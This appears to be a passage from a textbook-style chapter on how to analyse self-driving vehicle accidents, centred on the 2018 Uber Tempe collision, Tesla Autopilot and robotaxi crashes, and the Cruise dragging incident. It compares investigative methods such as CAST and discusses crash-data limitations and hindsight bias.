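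NHTSA uses the reports to find crashes that merit further investigation, and an analyst can do the same. The reports are a poor basis for comparing companies. *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA's guide to the data, warns against assuming that they are statistically representative. A manufacturer whose cars transmit data after a crash will learn of more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. Companies do not have to disclose how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. They must also report a crash before they have verified the details, so first reports may be incomplete.

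Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was operating within its intended conditions, and the narrative of the crash. An analyst looking for causes needs these more than almost anything else in the report. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Tesla was withholding all narrative details of its robotaxi crashes as confidential business information.

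Tesla later refiled its older reports with the narratives included. The news site Electrek counted 17 incidents between July 2025 and March 2026. A remote operator was driving the car in at least two of them, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In one of them, in July 2025, a safety monitor in the car asked for help, and the operator took over, sped up and drove over the kerb into a metal fence. Both crashes were still recorded as crashes of an automated driving system, presumably because the system had been active within the previous 30 seconds. A random sample of five of the 17 incidents would have had about an even chance of including at least one of these two. But until Tesla released the narratives, an outsider could not have seen that remote driving was involved.

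Companies usually keep the most detailed evidence to themselves. In *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) point out that even the most comprehensive public datasets lack details such as the exact time of a crash, the speed at impact and the vehicles' precise movements. To find out why companies share so little, they interviewed twelve employees of self-driving car companies who work with data on crashes and near-crashes.

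Interviewees said that crash data are expensive to prepare and can reveal how a company's machine learning models work and how it improves them, so sharing is politically difficult even between teams in the same company. They also regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage that belonged to their employer. Twelve people are too few to represent a whole industry, and those who prepare such data may overrate its value to rivals. But if they are broadly right, aviation's practice of not punishing people who share safety data would not be enough for self-driving cars, because companies would still have a commercial reason to keep their data secret.

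Sandhaus and colleagues suggest separating knowledge that should be public from what can stay private. For example, companies might add dangerous road situations to a shared simulator without revealing how their software handles them. This would help engineers test other cars, but it would be less useful for accident analysis because the simulation would leave out company decisions that contributed to a crash.

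### How an early account can mislead

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room* (Condon, 2026) reported that the driver told police the car's self-driving software was on. Local authorities initially said so too. The street ends at a junction where drivers have to turn right, but the car went straight on. An analyst choosing accidents that week could reasonably have taken it as an example of software that failed to recognise the end of a road.

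The board's preliminary findings, NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), appeared on 15 July and pointed to a different explanation. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system, but had then overridden it by pressing the accelerator pedal all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed. Tesla's head of AI had said much the same on 22 June, according to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*. But Tesla had an interest in the outcome, and outsiders had little means of checking its statement until the board published its findings.

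The July account could also mislead an analyst. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* summarised the findings as showing that the driver, not the software, had caused the crash. But the NTSB is still determining the probable cause, according to its page. After an earlier fatal Tesla crash in Texas, NTSB (2021) warned readers not to draw any conclusions about the cause from a preliminary report.

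In the Katy case, nobody has yet established why the driver accelerated. The driver reported passing out, but investigators also found phone searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". Illness, a misplaced foot and impatience with the software would each suggest a different lesson. Engineers might also ask whether a car should accelerate to 70 mph on a residential street just because someone's foot is on the pedal. The crash may still belong in a set as a case of shared autonomy, though not for the reason that seemed obvious in June.

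An analyst can use early accounts to list candidates, but should wait for a finished investigation before making a final choice. Because a full investigation can take a year or more, a set of only finished cases will tend to describe older software. To offset this, the analyst can include a recent accident, label its cause as provisional, and replace the accident if the final report contradicts the reason for choosing it.

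## Finding causes in one accident: the 2018 Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. Macrae describes the collision as the first pedestrian death involving an autonomous vehicle.

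Few accidents offer analysts better evidence than the Tempe collision. The car recorded what its sensors detected and how its software responded, and a camera filmed the operator. Investigators spent twenty months on the case. Their report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), covers subjects ranging from the software to state law. Several researchers have since analysed the collision again with other methods, so we can compare their explanations.

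### The last six seconds

The driving system used radar, cameras and lidar to detect objects. It labelled each object as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other", then predicted the object's path. The table shows the software's record alongside the NTSB's analysis of where the operator was looking.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down towards a phone |
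| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects a "vehicle", outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | "Other", stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | "Vehicle", stationary | Looking down |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | "Vehicle", travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | "Bicycle", stationary | Looking down |
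| 2.5 | 44.6 | "Bicycle", travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | "Other", stationary, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | "Bicycle", in the car's path; emergency begins, but braking is on hold for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow gently | Looking at the road |
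| 0.02 | 39.0 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before the impact, but only because the software was preparing for a right turn at the next junction.

The sensors had detected Herzberg when the car was about 350 feet away, but the software failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path, largely because of how it handled labels. It based each prediction on an object's label and earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the label changed. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that "other" objects would stay still. For about four seconds, therefore, it predicted under every label it gave Herzberg that she would stay out of the car's way.

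Even if the software had labelled the pedestrian correctly, it might not have predicted the crossing immediately. Uber's engineers had not programmed it to consider that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might intend to cross. It could predict such a crossing only from the person's movement, after labelling them as a pedestrian continuously for some time.

When the software did recognise an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Engineers had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if a deceleration of no more than 7 metres per second squared could prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gently. It gave no alert when the delay began, so the operator heard one only 0.2 seconds before impact.

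A rough calculation shows how much these rules mattered. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a stops in a distance of v²/2a. At 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) and the braking limit of 7 m/s², that is about 27 metres. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from the point of impact when the emergency began. If it had braked fully at that moment, it would have reached that point roughly 0.4 seconds later, at about 17 mph instead of 39. According to Macrae, police calculated that Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to get clear, so the extra time might just have let her escape.

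However, the engineers had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. Removing the delay alone would have achieved little, because at that rate the car would have needed up to 1.4 seconds to reach full braking and would probably still have hit her at 30 mph or more. In its findings, the NTSB criticised the rule against braking when a crash was unavoidable but did not mention the limit on build-up, which Uber later raised fourfold.

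The operator had more time to react than the software gave her. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. Herzberg appears in the dashboard video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at night found that people could see much better than the camera could. A police officer driving the same car slowly along the road could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away.

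The operator said she had been attending to the tablet that controlled the test equipment, but the tablet recorded no such activity, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 23 times in the last three minutes. On the previous lap, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road.

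### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to watch a machine less carefully when it seldom fails. The NTSB attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it cited were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

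Uber had removed several safeguards before the accident. Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched this off whenever it took control. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the collision with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Volvo's braking system would have avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

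The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, supported the result with a track test of the same car model at the same speed. The car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed sharply before hitting it.

In autumn 2017, Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in each car. The second operator had recorded unusual events on a laptop, and Uber decided that a new tablet made this simple enough for the driver to do alone. Using one operator per car also allowed Uber to run more cars. Other companies chose differently, and Fortune (2019) reported that GM's Cruise used two operators.

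Uber prohibited phone use but rarely checked the videos from inside its cars. It still caught 18 operators breaking the rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and it dismissed nine and retrained the others. Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan. Its head of operations also had to act as safety manager, despite having no experience in the role.

Uber's accident record gave little warning of the Tempe collision. Its cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016. In 33 of these, another vehicle had hit the test car, usually from behind, and in none had the test car hit a pedestrian. Anyone counting these incidents would have concluded that rear-end crashes were the main problem, as Favarò and colleagues did for California. The operators' experience was a better warning. They told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away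 from crosswalks. Uber even trained them for this hazard with motorised dummies, although another part of the company had left it out of the software.

Regulators had not asked Uber how it managed such risks. NHTSA invited companies to submit safety self-assessments but neither required nor evaluated them. By late 2019 only 16 companies had submitted one, although 62 held permits to test in California. Arizona required a written statement from companies that tested cars with nobody inside, but Uber did not have to submit one because its cars carried an operator.

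The NTSB's statement of probable cause emphasized the operator's distraction, but none of its six recommendations is addressed to operators. Two are for NHTSA, two for Arizona, one for an association of state vehicle authorities and one for Uber. The board apparently thought that the distraction best explained this crash, but that institutions could do more to prevent future crashes.

### Applying CAST

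CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is a five-step method that applies Leveson's view of safety as a control problem to a single accident. The NTSB did not use CAST, but its report contains most of the evidence an analyst would need to apply it.

In the first step, the analyst defines the loss, the hazard and the limits that should have prevented them, then sets out the events without judging anyone. At Tempe, the loss was a pedestrian's death, and the hazard was that the car was moving towards a person without enough distance to stop. The limit that should have applied was a safe stopping distance, and the analyst has to find out why no one and nothing kept it. The analyst can already draw questions from the timeline, such as why the operator heard no alert when the emergency began.

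The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. The software controlled the car, and the operator supervised both. Uber's engineers controlled the software's design, while its managers decided how many operators each car carried and how closely to check on them. Arizona controlled access to its roads, and NHTSA set national vehicle standards. Alerts, camera footage, operators' reports and self-assessments were supposed to carry information back to these controllers.

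In the third step, the analyst asks why each controller's decisions seemed reasonable at the time. Software has no reasons of its own, so to explain its behaviour the analyst asks about the people who designed it.

| Controller | Why its decisions may have seemed reasonable | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode | A colleague in the car, an early alert and regular checks on her attention |
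| Uber's engineers | Needless hard braking is dangerous too, and they expected the operator to step in | A design that allowed for people crossing away from crosswalks |
| Uber's managers | The tablet made recording easier, and single operators allowed more cars | A safety manager to assess what else the second operator contributed |
| Arizona | A person in each car could take over | Any review of how companies supervised that person |
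| NHTSA | Binding rules might hold back a new technology | A way to judge whether a company was testing safely |

Some of these reasons are inferences. Uber explained its engineering and staffing decisions to investigators, but the operator denied using her phone, so she gave no reason for watching it. To explain her behavior, the NTSB used research on complacency, which has found that people become worse at noticing a system's failures as those failures become rarer.

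That explanation fits the final trip, on which she had gone 19 minutes without having to take over. It fits less well with press reports, cited by Macrae, that Uber's cars had recently needed human intervention every one to three miles. Perhaps this route was easier than most, or perhaps boredom on a long evening shift explains more than trust in the machine does.

The fourth step is to examine the structure as a whole, and this is where CAST adds the most to the NTSB's account. Uber's engineers switched off Volvo's braking system and suppressed some of their own system's braking because an operator was there to intervene. Its managers removed the second operator, which gave the remaining one more to do. Arizona didn't ask for a safety plan as long as someone was in the car. Each decision was defensible alone, but together they made one person the last safeguard against several kinds of failure.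 Hardly anyone checked whether that person was watching the road, and nobody was responsible for tracking how many other safeguards depended on the operator's attention.

An analyst using CAST would also consider the city of Tempe, a controller that the NTSB's findings leave out. The city had laid a decorative brick path across the central reservation beside the crash site. It looked like a walkway, although signs prohibited pedestrians from crossing there. After the accident, the city replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on. Investigators could not establish how Herzberg reached the central reservation, so the path may have played no part, but an analyst looking for everyone who influenced the distance between cars and pedestrians would check whether it did.

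In the fifth step, the analyst turns these flaws into recommendations. Uber had made many of the obvious changes by the time it resumed testing in December 2018. It restored the second operator, installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on after moving its own radars to another frequency. The updated software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and could predict that a pedestrian might cross anywhere.

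Uber reported that the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg in a simulation of the accident. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of general safety because the engineers already knew which accident they had to prevent.

The whole-structure analysis also suggests a rule that no one should remove a safeguard without checking which others rely on it. Such a rule, unlike a better pedestrian detector, might have led Uber's managers to ask in 2017 whether a lone operator could still do everything the engineers' design assumed.

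### Other explanations of the same collision

Macrae used the collision to build a general framework of risk. The study drew on 48 documents: 18 from the NTSB, seven from Uber and its reviewers, and 23 press reports. Macrae labelled each relevant detail, grouped similar labels and compared the groups with existing theories of accidents. This produced 24 patterns from five sources of risk.

Structural risks arise from how parts of a system depend on each other. At Tempe, each wrong label led to a wrong prediction, which delayed the emergency response. Organisational risks include the missing safety plan and the loss of the second operator. Technological risks come from the machine's limits, such as the loss of an object's earlier positions. Epistemic risks concern what people know or fail to learn. For example, Uber reportedly took several days to review some serious near misses, including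 one in which a car drove onto the pavement. One manager thought the fleet was producing more incidents than the company could study and, a few days before Herzberg's death, recommended: "do not drive the cars more than is necessary".

Cultural risks come from shared values and assumptions. Uber reportedly wanted to launch a driverless taxi service by the end of 2018 and paid close attention to how many miles its cars had driven. Staff had no authority to stop testing if they thought it was unsafe. Macrae connects these pressures to specific decisions. The push for more miles was reportedly one reason Uber used single operators, and the wish for a smoother ride reportedly encouraged it to suppress hard braking.

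Uber told the NTSB that it suppressed braking because of false alarms. Another possible explanation is that managers wanted a comfortable ride to impress passengers or executives, but the evidence for this comes mainly from journalists' sources inside the company, which outsiders cannot easily check. The explanations could both be true, since false alarms also make a ride uncomfortable, but they lead to different remedies. Better detection might be enough if false alarms were the whole problem, but if managers were trying to impress people, the company would also need to protect safety decisions from commercial targets.

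In *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident*, Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli (2023) tested whether a common form of safety analysis would identify everyone whose decisions mattered. They drew a bow-tie diagram, which places an undesirable event in the middle, its possible causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Barriers on the left should prevent the event, and barriers on the right should limit the harm. Here the central event was a pedestrian in the car's path, and the barriers included object detection, the operator and emergency braking.

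The diagram explicitly showed only the roles of Uber, the operator and the emergency services. It left out regulators, because analysts do not usually draw a barrier that has never existed. It also treated Uber as a single unit, although engineers, managers and directors had made different decisions.

Ryan Conmy and colleagues then listed the NTSB's findings and matched each to a role, its duties and its legal liability. They marked 11 items as definite contributions to the accident. Six were Uber's, three belonged to regulators or lawmakers, and the operator and Herzberg had one each, which shows how little of the NTSB's own account concerns the operator. The totals do not measure blame, because one serious lapse can matter more than six small ones, and someone could divide the same failings into more or fewer items.

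*Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2024), written for the International Council on Systems Engineering, builds on several older methods. One is the Management Oversight and Risk Tree (MORT), a branching set of questions about whether an organisation's controls were adequate. The paper combines this with Reason's Swiss cheese model and a "cybernetic" model of risk, which treats safety as depending on control and feedback at every level from government to the workplace. It also draws on psychological research into biased judgement.

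Appicharla argues that safety standards for testing automated vehicles concentrate on engineering and individual behaviour, and pay too little attention to organisations and to biases in decision-making. One such bias is "techno-solutionism", the tendency to treat a problem as purely technical and overlook its social setting. This criticism fits Uber's decision to replace the second operator and their laptop with a tablet, which left no second person to watch the road or notice that the remaining operator was looking at a phone.

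| Analysis | What the analyst looks for | What stands out at Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB | A probable cause and contributing factors | A distracted operator and a weak safety culture |
| CAST | Inadequate controls, and why decisions made sense | Several safeguards that relied on one unsupervised person |
| Macrae | Patterns across five sources of risk | Commercial pressure and slow learning inside Uber |
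| Ryan Conmy and colleagues | Barriers, and who was responsible for them | The number of contributing factors that belonged to Uber |
| Appicharla | Latent failures and biases at every level | Standards that neglect organisations and biased judgement |

The analyses broadly agree that the accident had organisational as well as individual causes. The NTSB, Macrae, and Ryan Conmy and colleagues all criticise Uber for depending on an operator's attention without checking it. Their agreement is weaker support than three independent analyses would provide, because the later studies relied heavily on the NTSB's report. Ryan Conmy and colleagues also used Macrae's study as one of their three main sources. If the NTSB had overlooked something, the later researchers would probably have overlooked it too, unless a journalist had found it.

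The analyses differ more on the deeper causes, partly because they used different methods and evidence. Macrae, nearly half of whose documents were press reports, emphasises commercial pressure, while the NTSB says little about it. An analyst who adds research on bias to a method is likely to find biases. A CAST analyst looks for missing feedback, and almost any organisation will lack some. Such findings can still be correct, but engineers should be more confident about a cause, such as the lack of checks on operators, that direct evidence supports and that appears whichever method they use.

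### Hindsight and blame

Appicharla warns of two errors that come from knowing how the Tempe collision ended. Hindsight bias leads people to overestimate how much they would have foreseen, and outcome bias leads them to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew. For example, a manager who removed the second operator from a fleet's vehicles might have been praised for efficiency if the fleet had never hurt anyone.

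One way to limit both errors is to ask what someone at Uber could have known on 17 March 2018. The company knew that pedestrians crossed away from crosswalks, because it trained operators for this, and that operators used their phones, because it had caught 18 of them. Research on complacency had been available for decades. Criticizing Uber for neglecting these risks therefore relies little on hindsight. It would be harsher to expect the engineers to have foreseen that the software would relabel one person with a bicycle so many times, although they could have tested how relabeling affected its predictions.

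In a separate statement, Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, refused to call the event an accident because it was "predictable and avoidable", and wrote that only the exact time and place had been unforeseeable. The individual risks were foreseeable, but the particular combination was far from obvious, since Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the fatal collision.

Hindsight can also make "safety culture" too easy an explanation. The NTSB judged Uber's culture inadequate partly because its supervision was poor, then cited that culture as a reason for the poor supervision. It also cited Uber's failure to carry out its own drug tests, though it concluded that operator impairment was not a factor in the crash. The missing tests are evidence of careless management but do not explain why the car hit Herzberg, and an investigator could probably find similar lapses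 in companies that have had no accidents.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to hold the nearest human responsible, even if that person had little control over it. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

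Ryan Conmy and colleagues noted in 2023 that only the operator faced legal action over the Tempe collision, and that no court tested Uber's liability because the company settled privately with Herzberg's family. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The operator still bore some of the responsibility. She had trained for the job, knew that the company banned phones, and could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. Elish can accept this and still question why the operator's failure should count as the cause when other people's failures count only as contributions.

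The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the collision or reduced its force. Volvo's simulations suggest that its braking system, which was disabled, would probably have done the same, and Uber's suggest the same of its later software. If a cause is something without which the accident would probably not have happened, then the operator's inattention, the disabled braking system and the earlier software were all causes. The facts alone do not single out one of them. The NTSB says it does not assign fault or blame, but many readers will remember only the person named in its statement of probable cause.

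The recorded evidence also makes the person at the wheel the easiest to criticise. Investigators could time each of the operator's glances to a fraction of a second, but they had no comparable recording of the discussions in which Uber's managers decided that one operator was enough. An inquiry that simply follows the most detailed data will therefore tend to find the cause in the operator's behaviour.

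Structured methods can correct for some of this. CAST requires the analyst to examine managers and regulators as well as operators, and to look for the reasons behind each decision before criticising it. Macrae's framework similarly makes analysts check for "cultural" and "epistemic" causes, even if they find none. In the bow-tie study, the diagram left out regulators, but a separate list of roles included them.

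Analysts using any of these methods still know the outcome and still lack evidence that nobody recorded. They can also end up shifting blame from the operator to managers, if they replace "the operator was careless" with "the managers had a poor safety culture" and stop there. Analysts could test how much a method helps by giving several teams the same evidence, hiding the outcome from some of them, and comparing which decisions each team criticised.

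## From the causes of particular accidents to general safety challenges

An explanation of the Tempe collision is most useful to Uber, which could restore the second operator and correct its pedestrian labels. A company that makes survey boats can't apply those fixes, so it can learn from the collision only if someone restates the causes as a problem that its boats might share.

To identify a general safety challenge from a particular accident, an analyst removes the details specific to its place and day, then states the mechanism, which is how the remaining factors combined to cause harm. The analyst also names the conditions under which the mechanism would operate again and looks for it in another accident. With only one case, the analyst can only guess which details are local.

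### Three Tesla crashes

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph near Williston, Florida, when a lorry turned left across its path. Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, was controlling the steering and speed. Neither Autopilot nor the driver braked, and the driver died when the car passed under the trailer. The NTSB found that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip, and that the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time.

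Tesla admitted that its sensors had failed to distinguish the white trailer from a bright sky, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. The NTSB gave the broader explanation that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise vehicles crossing its path. An analyst who considered only the first explanation might conclude that the challenge was to detect pale objects against pale backgrounds.

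Leaving out the trailer's colour, we might describe the mechanism as follows. A driving system handles an open road so well that the driver stops watching, and then the system meets a hazard that its makers had left to the driver. This can happen again if drivers have come to trust the system and can use it where such hazards occur, and if the system is slow to detect their inattention.

A similar crash occurred on 1 March 2019 in Delray Beach, Florida. A Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot was travelling at about 69 mph when a lorry crossed the highway in front of it. Again, neither the driver nor Autopilot braked, and the car went under the trailer, killing the driver. The sun had not yet risen, so a bright sky could not have contributed to the crash.

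The Delray Beach crash also suggests that drivers can lose attention without a long stretch of automation just beforehand. In a chapter on human factors, Merat and Louw call for better knowledge of how drivers can stay vigilant during prolonged periods of automation, which fits the 37 minutes at Williston. But the Delray Beach driver had switched Autopilot on only about ten seconds before the impact. Perhaps he had learned to trust it on earlier trips, or turned it on because he wanted to do something else.

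On 23 March 2018, in Mountain View, California, Autopilot steered a Tesla Model X out of its motorway lane and into the paved wedge beside an exit. The car then sped up and hit the end of a barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver, who had probably been playing a game on his phone. No other vehicle had crossed the car's path, and Tesla had designed Autopilot for this kind of road.

| Crash | Hazard | Time on Autopilot | Effect of keeping Autopilot off roads with cross traffic | Effect of a reliable check on attention |
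|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston | Crossing lorry | 37 minutes of the trip | Driver would have had to steer | Could have helped |
| Delray Beach | Crossing lorry | About 10 seconds | Driver would have had to steer | Could have helped only if it worked within seconds |
| Mountain View | Barrier beside an exit | About 19 minutes | None | Could have helped |

Comparing the Williston and Mountain View crashes shows that developers face two separate challenges, which look like one at Williston. They have to keep a system within the conditions it can handle, and they have to keep its supervisor attentive. A company could solve the first completely and still have a crash like the one in Mountain View.

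The NTSB drew similar lessons in its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM*, a response to the regulator's early plans for rules on automated driving. Citing several crashes, including those at Williston and Delray Beach, the NTSB stressed the importance of driver engagement and of matching a vehicle's automation to suitable operating conditions.

Three crashes involving one manufacturer might reveal only a weakness in its product. The Tempe crash involved a different car, different software and a trained operator working for a different company, so the problem of attention extends beyond Tesla and private motorists. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, also considered fatal accidents involving both development and series-production vehicles. It argued that technical measures alone could not reduce the risks to a tolerable level, and that operating procedures, safety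 management and regulation were also needed.

Attributing all four accidents simply to human inattention would hide what engineers can change. The University of York's *Considering human/machine interactions* suggests that failures usually attributed to human error may stem from wrong design assumptions. In this case, the assumption was that people would keep watching a machine that seldom needed them. *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles*, which discusses the Mountain View findings, likewise considers not only distraction but also how drivers become familiar with a system, how its interface supports a shared task and how it monitors them.

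### How far to generalise

An analyst can also remove too much detail. "Autopilot missed a white trailer" is too narrow to help a shipbuilder, but "people and machines must work well together" is too vague to test, and is the kind of generality the SASWG wanted to avoid. A sensible place to stop is the broadest statement that an engineer could still test. For the problem of attention, an engineer can measure how long a supervisor looks away before the machine responds, and how soon that person can then take over safely.

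*Towards a Framework for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2019) uses a few accidents to identify general problems of machine perception and shared autonomy. A perception problem arises when a machine acts on incorrect information about its surroundings. At Tempe, the software kept changing its classification of Herzberg, and at Mountain View, the vision software lost track of the correct lane. A shared autonomy problem arises when the person who is supposed to correct the machine cannot do so in time.

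Perception errors and inattentive supervision could both occur on a ship or a farm. However, these accidents are poor evidence of how serious each problem is alone, because most of them involved both. A perception error is much less dangerous if an alert supervisor catches it, and an inattentive supervisor may do no harm for months if the system's perception is good. To judge the problems separately, engineers need tests that vary one and hold the other constant.

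### When the vehicle has already stopped

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before it stopped. It then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical evidence. They reported in January 2024 that the software had detected a collision but classified it as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash, but it was disastrous with a person under the car.

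Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, drew safety recommendations from the findings of the investigators, who had not set out to make any themselves. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), he argued that robotaxis need to respond to mishaps near them and to build an accurate picture of the scene after a collision. Developers often plan for a troubled vehicle to reach a "minimal risk condition", usually a stop in a safe place. Koopman considered this strategy inadequate for complex situations, where trying to reach the safe place may itself cause harm. He also criticised Cruise's reluctance to admit what had happened, which made the consequences for the company much worse.

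In general terms, an abnormal event makes a machine's model of its surroundings unreliable, and the machine then uses that model to choose its next move. This can recur wherever a machine acts by itself after a collision and cannot detect what is touching it or beneath it. For example, a warehouse robot that breaks a worker's ankle might then reverse over the worker's foot to clear the aisle.

Tesla's robotaxis offer a partial comparison. When their software cannot proceed, a remote operator may drive the car. By October 2026, Tesla had reported 36 robotaxi incidents, including five crashes during remote driving (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*).

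| Date | City | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | Metal fence | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | Construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | Tree stump | 2 mph |
| August 2026 | Dallas | Parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | Dumpster | 1 mph |

In at least four of the five cases, the car had already stopped or someone had asked for help. Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that in Houston, for instance, the car had stopped on a dead-end street and the operator drove it onto a grassy slope. In Dallas, the car was wedged between a concrete mixer and the parked SUV.

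Lambert points out that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but this is almost inevitable because companies report crashes and not successful takeovers. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, similarly refers to remote operators "intervening 5 times", but five is the number of reported crashes. If operators had taken over 50 times, the crash rate would be one in ten, compared with one in 10,000 if they had taken over 50,000 times. The reports show that remote driving can lead to crashes, but we can't calculate the risk without knowing the total number of takeovers.

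They also don't explain why the operators hit large stationary objects. A narrow camera view, a delay in the video link or unfamiliar controls could each be the cause. Operators may also face a disproportionate share of tight spaces where any driver might scrape something.

If a poor view was the reason, the Cruise and Tesla crashes share the challenge of moving a vehicle safely once it has left normal operation. The remedy would then differ from the one for Williston, where the driver could have seen the lorry had he looked. A remote operator may look hard at a screen and still lack the necessary information, so more attention would help little.

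### Testing the 2018 list against later accidents

The SASWG published its list less than two months before the Tempe accident, so we can use accidents after publication to test how well the group anticipated them. We can count a problem as listed only if an engineer who read the entry before the accident would have known what to check. If an entry names the right subject but doesn't point to the failure, we count it as vague.

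The table applies this standard to the sixteen challenges as the textbook page *Safety* summarises them.

| Problem | Where it later appeared | Status in the 2018 list |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor not ready to intervene | Tempe | Listed, as driver readiness |
| Conflict between systems from different companies | Tempe, where Uber switched off Volvo's braking | Vague, as third-party risks in aviation |
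| Remote operator driving into an obstacle | Tesla robotaxis | Vague, as long communication paths at sea |
| Recognising people and predicting their movements | Tempe | Absent |
| Safe behaviour after a first impact | Cruise | Absent |
| Weak safety management or lack of openness in a company | Tempe and Cruise | Absent |
| Obstruction of emergency services | Robotaxis in several incidents | Absent |

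The problem with emergency services was visible by 2023. TTD's *Sample of Incidents Involving Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems* (2023), a list from a federation of US transport unions, includes a Cruise robotaxi that failed to yield and crashed into a fire engine. Walford reports that in July 2026 the head of NHTSA gave developers until the end of the month to stop their vehicles from entering emergency scenes and obstructing emergency vehicles. The 2018 list mentions connections between a car and its surroundings, but the summary is about communication technology, and a reader would be unlikely to think of a fire crew's hand signals.

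One clear success out of seven looks poor, and even that one was not purely a prediction, because the Williston crash had already revealed the problem. However, a problem's absence from a textbook's summary doesn't prove that the group overlooked it, since the summary may omit things that were in the original document. The group certainly knew about errors in machine perception, because Alexander and colleagues built their 2018 paper around a network that misreads medical images.

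Their paper also came closer to predicting the Tempe crash than the list did. They warned that people might come to trust an "advisory" system too much and stop cross-checking it. They argued that for a system to be truly advisory, the person must have an independent way to check its advice, and investigators must be able to consider cases where someone rejected the advice and things went badly without automatically condemning that person. They presented this about six weeks before an operator stopped checking Uber's software. But they were discussing advice from machines, and they had placed the problem among those close to a solution, which now seems optimistic.

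The group probably left safety management off the list deliberately, since it left such matters to companies' existing practice. This was reasonable only if companies had such a practice, and Uber did not. A list can therefore cover everything it was meant to cover and still omit a problem that contributes to the next fatal accident.

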